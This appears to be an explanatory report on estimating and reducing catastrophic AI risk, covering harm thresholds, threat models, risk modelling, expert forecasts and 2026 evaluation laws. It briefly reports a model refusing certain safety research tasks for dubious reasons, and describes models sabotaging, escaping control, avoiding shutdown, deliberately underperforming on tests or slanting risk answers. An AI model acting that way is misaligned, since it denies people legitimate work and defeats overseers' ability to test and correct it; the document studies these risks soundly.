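# Reducing catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and showing that the risk has fallen

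## What catastrophic risk from AI is and who tries to lower it

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems cause very large harm, or help people cause it, within a stated period. The harm might be an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help, a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals and power stations, or damage by an AI system that its operators can no longer control. Governments and AI companies try to lower the risk, mainly by requiring tests of new models, controlling the computing power used to train them and paying for safety research. No such catastrophe has occurred, so anyone who needs a figure for the risk has to estimate it, and the estimate can fall while the risk stays the same.

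Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Many developers keep the parameters private and sell access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run or alter it.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. A safeguard is a measure that makes harm less likely from a model with given abilities, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a pathogen. A filter on the developer's servers does not affect copies of an open-weight model running on other people's computers.

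### How large a harm has to be

There is no agreed size at which a harm becomes catastrophic. One of the lowest lines is in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy. The law covers the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have done one of three things:

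- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This definition would exclude a thousand unconnected frauds of $2 million each, because no single incident reaches the threshold. It would also exclude harm from information that was already public in much the same form. Legislators chose the threshold of 50 people in the final law; a California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives 100.

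OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses two thresholds of harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, uses nearly the same figures as the Californian law, but its threshold of more than 50 people covers only deaths, while the law also counts serious injuries. In its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own policy, "severe harm" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. That threshold may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the policy in August 2026.

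Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, without a figure, and gives existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. European law uses the term "systemic risk" instead. A template for company policies by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, describes systemic risks as ones that could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society, also without a figure.

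Researchers who ask people to estimate the probability of a catastrophe need a numerical threshold for one, and they tend to set it much higher than California did. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or intangible harm on a comparable scale. They compare their results with forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths.

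Probabilities for different thresholds of harm cannot be compared. Fewer events meet a higher threshold, so a person with consistent beliefs will give a smaller probability for a million deaths than for fifty. No fixed factor converts a probability for one threshold into one for another. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports tournament forecasts of the same hazard, engineered pathogens, at two thresholds. Superforecasters, who have strong records in earlier forecasting contests, gave a median of 0.8% for a catastrophe and 0.01% for human extinction, a ratio of eighty to one. Biorisk experts gave 3% and 1%, a ratio of three to one. The experts' figure was therefore about four times the superforecasters' for catastrophe, but a hundred times theirs for extinction.

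Two risk estimates are comparable only if they cover the same period and the same event, as well as drawing the same line. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year if the chance is the same every year, so the 10% would look misleadingly high beside an annual figure. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full version of the epidemic study, reports a median expert estimate of 0.3% a year, but this covers epidemics that people cause with or without AI. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if models reached certain abilities, and that increase is the part relevant to AI.

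A single threshold for catastrophe can cover very different levels of harm. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, an attempt to turn evaluation results into risk figures, equates 12,000 expected deaths with roughly $100 billion. At that rate, the expert survey's $100 billion threshold is about an eightieth as severe as a million deaths. An expert who pictured a financial loss was therefore using a much lower threshold than one who pictured a pandemic, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have focused on different kinds of harm.

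### The routes to catastrophe

A threat model is a described route by which AI could lead to catastrophe. Developers and governments mostly work with three:

- **Misuse.** People use a model to build a biological or chemical weapon, or to carry out a cyberattack, that would otherwise be beyond their skill or means.
- **Models acting against their operators' intentions.** An AI system with access to important computers or decisions sabotages, deceives or escapes control, whether it is pursuing a goal of its own or making a mistake in a high-stakes setting.
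- **Automated AI research that outruns oversight.** Models take over the work of AI researchers, and new abilities arrive faster than people can test or control them.

The official lists overlap but differ. OpenAI's governance framework adds harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, while SB 53 does not name automated research. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. But the company's own August 2026 risk report left cyberattacks out of its core threat models, which the blogger Zvi called odd in the post *Anthropic Risk Report*.

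Zvi has a point, because in September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even in well-defended systems and without a human directing each step. However, a cyberattack may not do enough damage by itself to count as catastrophic, depending on the definition. It could fairly easily meet California's $1 billion threshold but might not amount to "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

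### Risk as a sum

A simple formula puts the threat models together:

$$R = \sum_i p_i \times h_i$$

Here *i* runs over the listed threat models, *p* is the probability that a given threat model leads to a catastrophe within a year, and *h* is the average harm if it does, in a common unit such as deaths or dollars. Multiplying *p* by *h* gives the expected harm from that threat model, and adding up the results for the whole list gives *R*, the expected harm per year. *R* leaves out any threat model that isn't on the list, however dangerous it is.

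Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes the same calculation in a footnote, under the name "expected" damages. The company says it sometimes makes rough estimates of this kind and sometimes reasons informally. This is probably typical, since people use the formula more often to think clearly than to produce a number.

The bioterrorism study does produce one. Its author assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly probability of an epidemic from a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the author equates with 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the 0.85-percentage-point rise gives the implied *h*, about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If the typical epidemic killed a tenth as many people, the expected harm would be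 a tenth as large with the same probabilities.

Expected harms can be added even when the events are linked, but probabilities cannot. If two threat models each have a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, and the same failure would set off both, the chance of at least one catastrophe is somewhere between 10% and 20%. Saeri and colleagues warn against adding up their 24 probabilities for this reason.

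A risk estimate can also count the same harm twice, because automated research and sabotage do much of their damage by making the other routes to catastrophe more likely. In its February report, Anthropic reasons that if sabotage by models raised the likelihood of a later global catastrophe by half, the expected harm of the sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophe itself. An analyst can enter this extra harm as its own term or as a higher *p* for the later catastrophe, but entering it in both places inflates the total.

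The main policies act on different parts of the sum. Evaluation requirements are meant to lower *p* by revealing a dangerous ability early enough for the developer to add safeguards or hold the model back. An evaluation changes only the estimate of the risk until somebody acts on the result. Controls on computing power are meant to lower *p* by limiting who can train the most capable models and how soon. Funding for safety research is meant to lower *p* in later years by producing safeguards and tests that do not exist yet. None of these three policies does much about *h*. To reduce it, Anthropic proposes public spending on disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure, which would limit the damage from an attack whatever its source.

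### Whose risk, and lower than what

The same formula can describe the risk from one model, one developer or all AI together, and risk can fall at one of these levels without falling at the others. For example, if a developer halves the risk from each of its models but releases four times as many, its total risk doubles, assuming the risks simply add.

Anthropic assesses its activities as a whole, including models that it runs only internally, and gives two verdicts for each threat model. "Marginal" risk is what its systems add to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. "Absolute" risk is what the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. Both are useful, but neither is the actual total, because absolute risk assumes that other developers resemble Anthropic and marginal risk leaves out the risk they already pose. Marginal risk can also mislead.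 If six companies sell equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that it adds almost nothing to what the other five provide, and someone who read all six statements could wrongly conclude that there is no risk.

The public's safety depends on the total risk from all AI developers, over which a single company has limited influence. Anthropic argues in its scaling policy that if one careful developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. This is a real collective action problem, but it is also a convenient argument for a company that wants to keep building. Whether it holds in a given case depends on how rivals would respond.

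"Lower" also needs a comparison. One can compare the risk now with the risk last year, or with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened over the same period without the policy. The estimated risk in the counterfactual is the baseline. Suppose the yearly probability of a catastrophe is 0.2% and would rise to 1% within two years because models are improving. A policy that limits the risk to 0.6% has worked, although the risk has tripled. A risk can also fall for reasons unrelated to the policy, and the policy's supporters will be tempted to take the credit. Judging a policy therefore requires the comparison with the counterfactual, which is harder to make because nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy.

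### Who does the work

Developers build the models, run most of the evaluations and add the safeguards. Few of them work at the frontier. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*, SB 53's main duties apply to about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

Legislatures decide what developers must do and disclose. The European Union has its AI Act, and Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that California's SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Under California's approach, companies design their own risk management and publish the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims. Companies have this role because they hold much of the relevant expertise.

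Some governments have also set up institutes that test models. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model sometimes refused, for dubious reasons, to take part in certain safety research tasks. Anthropic reports that it had not noticed this in its own testing.

Outside evaluators do similar work without being part of government. They test models and, increasingly, review developers' reasoning. For example, METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and published its opinion of the argument.

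Funders of safety research and of some of this outside scrutiny include governments, philanthropic foundations and the developers themselves. Evaluators have a conflict of interest when the developer whose work they judge also pays them. Anthropic suggests government grants or a pooled fund, so that an evaluator's income does not depend on any one company it reviews.

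## Estimating the risk before a policy starts

A policy's baseline is the estimated risk without it. Analysts should make this estimate before the policy starts, because afterwards they will know which baseline makes the policy look good. The five stages are defining the event, choosing a method, collecting the inputs, combining them and reporting a range.

### Fixing the event

The estimate needs to specify a size of harm, a place and a period. An example is the probability of "a cyberattack that kills more than 1,000 people in France during 2027". If two people instead estimate the probability of "a major AI cyberattack in the next few years", they may have different events in mind and not know whether they disagree.

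The analyst must also define "without the policy". Saeri and colleagues told their experts to assume a business-as-usual world, in which companies and governments keep up their existing practices but add no further safeguards specific to AI. Without such an instruction, an expert who expects new laws anyway will include their effect in the estimate, and the policy will seem to achieve less than it does. If the policy will run for several years, the analyst needs a baseline figure for each year, since models keep improving.

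### One question or many

The easiest method is to ask people for one overall probability. Their answers can account for routes to catastrophe that nobody has written down, but don't show the reasoning behind the number. Two experts who both say 5% may be worried about different things.

A risk model breaks a threat model into steps, gives each step a probability or quantity, and combines these into a risk estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, the first to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure this way on a large scale. The paper, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, warns that the analogy with reactors is loose. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor fails, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI model.

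Most developers do neither of these things. They test whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability meant to trigger stronger safeguards. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that an ability is a source of risk but doesn't measure it. The amount of harm also depends on who wants to use the ability, against whom, and how good the defences are.

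### A method in six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete procedure for estimating risk, developed at the organisation SaferAI. The paper uses "baseline" to mean the risk when attackers have no AI. A policy's baseline includes the risk from attackers who use AI, so it corresponds to the AI-assisted figure that the method produces at the end.

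1. Choose the scenarios. The analysts list types of attacker, target and method, and combine them. For cyberattacks this gives 560 combinations, which they cut down by asking which have happened before, which are realistic and where AI would help most.
2. Break each scenario into factors. For misuse there are four: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The probability of success is itself a chain of steps, such as getting into a network and then running malicious code there.
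3. Estimate the risk without AI, using past incidents, statistics and expert review. To test the review, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities that they sent to one expert, who objected to all three.
4. Choose indicators of what AI can do. These are usually scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Trials that compare people working with and without AI are more informative, but they are expensive and soon out of date.
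5. Ask experts how AI changes each factor. The question takes this form: if this is the hardest benchmark task that a model can do, what is the value of the factor? The experts answer it for about five tasks of increasing difficulty.
6. Combine the answers. A computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times with experts chosen at random. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a range of results and shows how likely each part of the range is.

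The fifth step uses expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' judgements. Murray and colleagues use a version called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert answers alone, the group discusses the answers, each expert revises alone, and the analysts combine the revised figures. For every factor, experts give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Asking for all four is meant to reduce overconfidence. Saeri and colleagues use the related Delphi method, in which experts see each other's reasons over several rounds but stay anonymous, so nobody has to defer to a well-known colleague.

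All this is slow. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the hazard, and there are few of them.

Deciding how finely to divide a scenario takes judgement. Small steps are easier to estimate, and they show where an attacker is most likely to fail. But each expert may imagine a different way of carrying out a step, so the combined figure may not match any attack that could really happen. A long chain of steps also leaves out paths that an expert judging the attack as a whole would have allowed for, perhaps without noticing.

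### An invented example

Suppose a government wants to estimate the yearly risk of a cyberattack that kills more than 1,000 people in its territory. Experts give it the following figures, which are made up for illustration.

| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that would try | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Attempts per group per year | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 2% | 4% |
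| Chance that a success kills more than 1,000 people | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| **Yearly risk (all four multiplied)** | **0.0125%** | **0.2%** | **3.2%** |

In the central case, ten groups make one attempt a year between them, 2% of attempts succeed, and a tenth of the successes kill more than 1,000 people. That gives an expected 0.002 such attacks a year, which for numbers this small is nearly the same as a 0.2% annual chance of at least one. The high value of each of the four factors is four times the low value, so the highest product is 256 times the lowest (4 × 4 × 4 × 4).

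The full range is too wide if the experts' errors are unrelated, because an overestimate of one factor will often offset an underestimate of another. Suppose that each low and high value are the ends of a 90% range, and that a factor is as likely to be double its central value as half of it. The 90% range for the product is then about 0.05% to 0.8%, a sixteenfold spread. If the errors all go in the same direction, the spread is again 256-fold.

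Risk factors usually partly depend on each other. Most current models treat them as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Adding detail makes this problem worse, because going from five factors to ten raises the number of possible links between pairs from 10 to 45.

Links between factors also change the average risk, because high values raise it more than low values reduce it. In the example, the average is about 0.29% if the errors are independent and 0.83% if they are fully linked, although the central estimate is 0.2% in both cases. An analyst who publishes only the average could almost triple the reported risk by changing this one assumption.

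The relative change in risk from a policy is easier to estimate than the total risk. A policy that halved the number of groups would halve every figure in the bottom row, whichever column is right. So two risk models can give very different estimates of yearly damage and still produce the same ranking of policies, though the ranking does not show whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### What the method produced for cyberattacks

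*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the six steps to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. It measures AI's abilities with two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking-contest tasks) and BountyBench (40 real security flaws). It measures harm as expected economic damage per year, so most of the study is about ordinary cybercrime, not catastrophe.

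The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers instead prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to play five different security experts.

The estimated risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and it increased most for phishing. It was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could do every benchmark task. In some scenarios AI increased the risk mainly by bringing in more attackers, and in others mainly by making attacks more successful or more damaging.

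In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But the estimates also fell partly because of the method. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than their starting ranges, and cutting off the high end of a range lowers the average. A risk estimate can therefore fall because the estimator has become more confident, even if attackers' abilities haven't changed.

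Human and simulated experts both estimated the risk in the small-business scenario. Their probabilities were close, differing by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

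Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The humans made some odd judgements. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently by overlooking the starting value, and another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. Experts whose answers were far from the group's average did not consistently give wider ranges. Murray and colleagues advise against using the cyber study's exact numbers for decisions at this stage. This is sensible, and the direction of the results is more reliable than their size.

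### AI in place of human experts

Simulated experts are cheap and can answer thousands of questions. Participants in the 2026 workshop were interested but uneasy. Simulated experts can give consistent and plausible answers, but no one has shown that their answers about AI risk are accurate. The answers depend on the training data, and policymakers may not trust them even if they are as good as those of human experts.

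The method is also circular, because an AI system is helping to estimate the danger of systems like itself. In the cyber study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the risk, and its own Cybench score represented the best current AI. This may have been harmless in 2025, but it is more worrying with later models, which may recognise what the questions are for and slant their answers. Jackson and colleagues favour combining AI estimates with human oversight. It would be reasonable to let AI make the first estimates for hundreds of factors and have human experts concentrate on the few that change the result most.

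### The tournament and the attempt to close the gap

Risk models exist for only a few threat models so far. The best-known figures for the risk from AI as a whole come from asking people to estimate it directly.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biology, nuclear war and other hazards. They made forecasts alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams where they tried to persuade each other. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the results, published in 2023, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%, a gap that months of debate had done little to narrow.

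These figures are now mainly of historical interest. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, reports that a 2025 follow-up found both groups had badly underestimated short-term progress in AI. This is a reason to trust the low figure less, but it doesn't show that the high figure is correct, because people who misjudge the speed of progress can still be right about the danger.

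The organisers then tried a more intensive format, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people concerned about AI held discussions with 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Such small changes aren't unusual in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers who had taken part in such projects, only about a third reported a clear change of belief.

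Part of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups expected AI that outperforms humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking to arrive by 2100. The concerned group put the chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from what has often happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived.

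The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The median pair of participants had estimates 22.7 percentage points apart, and the answer to one of the top questions would be expected to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points, or 5%.

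On average, more than 21 points of disagreement would remain after the answer was known, which suggests that a few more years of evidence is unlikely to settle the matter. The institute acknowledges a limit to this figure. When people disagree a lot, no single question is likely to settle it, or they would already disagree less. Several answers together might reduce the disagreement further, though the study did not measure how the questions were related. A government that has to act before 2030 should still plan for the disagreement to continue, and prefer policies that make sense across much of the range of estimates.

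### Later panels

More recent panels have asked related questions about different events and periods. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues' panel gave a mean probability of 21.5% that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years under business as usual. The threshold of harm was much lower than the tournament's, so this estimate can't be compared directly with the tournament's 12% by 2100.

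*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, another Forecasting Research Institute project. In 2025, a quarter of its experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. Questions like this let analysts see which experts are good at forecasting AI progress, but they do not directly test judgement about catastrophe.

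The estimate also depends on who is surveyed and which average is used. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median was 5%, but their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60% to a similar question among people who had chosen to attend a talk at Harvard. Anyone who uses expert estimates as a baseline needs to state which average they used and how they found the experts.

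### Should such numbers guide policy?

In a July 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against basing AI policy on estimates of extinction risk. They consider three possible sources for a probability. The first is the record of similar events, which insurers use, but nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has happened. The second is a well-tested theory, like the physics used to predict asteroid strikes, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, but a good record on ordinary forecasting questions does not show that someone can judge very rare events. They add that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of guesses that reasonable people can reject.

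Ten years without a catastrophe would do little to show whether the yearly risk was 0.1% or 1%, even though one is ten times the other. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is about 99% at the lower risk and still about 90% at the higher one.

The main argument for using numbers anyway is that verbal estimates are worse. Murray and colleagues note in their methodology paper that a forecast of a "significant" increase in cyber losses is hard to prove wrong, whereas a forecast of a tenfold increase can be compared with the next year's losses. Numbers also make it possible to set limits. For example, the US aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Governments also have to decide how much to spend on reducing a risk, even if they refuse to estimate it.

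Both sides are partly right, but they are mostly discussing different estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong against a single probability of extinction by 2100, which nobody can check and which depends heavily on who was asked. It is much weaker against a model of ransomware, which can draw on data from past attacks. The catastrophes that governments worry about fall between these cases, because there is evidence for some of the steps leading to them and only guesswork for others. A risk model of these catastrophes is useful for finding the step that people disagree about, but governments should not decide a policy on its overall estimate alone.

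### Separating ignorance from chance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, offers a partial solution. Lohn argues that a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those three sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But you have seen a star on only one of the six sides, so your "Belief" is 1/6. The three unseen sides could all have stars too, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is due to ignorance, and it shrinks as you see more sides.

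Applied to AI, an expert divides 100% between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability from the first two:

$$p = \frac{C}{C + N}$$

*C* is the certainty that a catastrophe will happen, and *N* is the certainty that it won't. An expert with *C* = 25% and *N* = 75% gives a probability of 25% and claims no ignorance. An expert with *C* = 0.1% and *N* = 0.3% gives the same probability but is 99.6% ignorant. A policymaker would want to know an expert's level of ignorance as well as the probability.

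The difference matters when analysts combine answers. In one of Lohn's examples, one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another, independent expert is 20% certain. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because both experts add evidence for a catastrophe and neither adds evidence against it. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the combined Belief is only 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for handling conflict between the answers.

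This sensitivity is also the method's weakness. The several rules for combining evidence can disagree, and some give paradoxical results. Experts also have less practice at stating Belief than probability, and they are still putting numbers on something they don't know. Lohn admits all this and proposes that analysts keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, but also ask how strong the evidence is for it and against it. These two questions take almost no effort to add to an elicitation, and they are worth asking even if the analyst never uses the mathematics.

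### Reporting the range and keeping it up to date

A published baseline should give the range, the averaging method, the assumptions about how factors are linked, and the threat models it leaves out. Workshop participants thought that many current estimates were lower bounds, because every risk model covers only some scenarios. A lower bound can help a government choose between policies, but it cannot show that a risk is below an acceptable limit, because that requires an estimate of how high the risk could be.

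Even a wide range can exclude the true risk. The ranges in the six-step method describe uncertainty about average harm, so Murray and colleagues expect the method to underestimate risks dominated by rare, enormous events, and they recommend modelling those separately. The method also assumes that tests reveal a model's full capabilities. If developers test too weakly, or models deliberately underperform, the estimates for every scenario will be too low.

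Researchers can check parts of a catastrophe model, for instance by predicting the result of a trial in which novices attempt a task with and without AI, but they can't check the whole model against outcomes that haven't occurred. Jackson and colleagues also suggest running several models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do, and using any disagreement between them to learn which assumptions matter. Estimates of the risk without AI will become harder to check, because attackers increasingly use AI in ways that outsiders can't see.

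The workshop participants generally preferred to update a model when the evidence changes, such as after the release of a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, rather than only on fixed dates. The analyst can prepare for this by listing each assumption with its evidence and what would overturn it. The analyst should also keep the original baseline on record, with the reasons for each change, so readers can tell a correction to the old estimate from an effect of the policy.

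## Requiring developers to evaluate their models

A rule that requires developers to evaluate their models must also specify what happens after a bad result. Its designers have to decide which developers it covers, what those developers must test and when, which results require action, what developers must disclose, and who can intervene if a developer makes the wrong decision.

### The rules in December 2026

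California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since copied most of it. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, shows how closely the Illinois law follows California's and New York's amended RAISE Act. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed its law on 6 July 2026. It is the first of the three to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), but its audits and safety frameworks don't start until 2028.

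The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

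The United States has no comparable federal law. Instead, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that President Trump told reporters the companies would be "policing each other". Trump also called the accord "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

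The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by then each company also aims to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

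| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force | In force from January 2027 | In stages, January 2027 and January 2028 | In force; Commission's powers since August 2026 | Voluntary |
| **Who it covers** | Models above 10²⁶ training operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | As California | As California | General-purpose models; strictest duties usually above 10²⁵ operations | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX |
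| **Testing** | Developer's own framework | As California | As California | Evaluation, including adversarial testing | Internal monitoring of abilities and alignment |
| **Safety information** | Public framework, and a public report at release | As California | As California, plus a public audit report | Documents for the Commission | Internal reports to a board committee |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | "Without undue delay" | None |
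| **Outside audit** | No | No | Every year from 2028 | Commission can appoint experts | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |
| **Power to stop a release** | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | As New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The maximum European fine for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue is $600 million. New York or Illinois could fine the same company at most $3 million, or 0.015% of its revenue, for a repeat violation. The state fines are too small to deter a company of that size, although bad publicity might.

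### Why California left so much to the companies

The three state laws let companies manage the risk themselves and have public bodies check their claims, an approach known as "trust but verify". The Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53 starts from an "evidence dilemma". Because AI changes so fast, a government that acts early may lock in ineffective rules, while one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious harm. California therefore makes companies produce evidence now so that legislators can write better rules later. Brookings similarly describes the aim as building an evidence base without freezing a valuable technology.

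This approach makes sense for risks that emerge gradually. If models keep causing small incidents, legislators should be able to learn from a few years of reports which rules they need. The case for it is weaker when a risk could go from no incidents to a catastrophe in one step, because the evidence would arrive too late.

The checking is also the less developed half of the approach. SB 53 doesn't require audits or give the state a right to test models. The Carnegie report itself concludes that California will need a stronger system of evaluation and better information on serious incidents. Its contributors know the subject well, but not all of them are disinterested. Since working on it, one has moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, and one to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports.

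### Who the rule covers

All four laws set a threshold for training compute, the total number of computing operations used to train a model. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations in the state laws and 10²⁵ in the European one. A developer can estimate its training compute before training starts, so it knows in advance whether a law will apply. When California's Department of Technology reviews the state's threshold each year, it must consider how early and how easily a developer can tell whether the law applies, and whether outsiders can check.

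The amount of compute used to build a model is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. A small model that specialises in biology might give more help with a pathogen than a much larger one that writes software. In AGORA's copy of the law, California's legislators accept that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that new legislation may be needed.

SB 53's revenue threshold protects small companies from paperwork, but a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. A company with revenue of $400 million that trains a model above the compute threshold must publish the model's release date, languages, intended uses and a few similar facts, and it must report critical incidents. But it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or any assessment of catastrophic risk.

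Legislators could instead apply the requirement to any model that reaches a dangerous level of ability. But a developer would then have to test its model to find out whether the requirement applied. Legislators could address this by requiring a short, cheap screening test from many developers and a full evaluation only from those whose models score high enough to cause concern.

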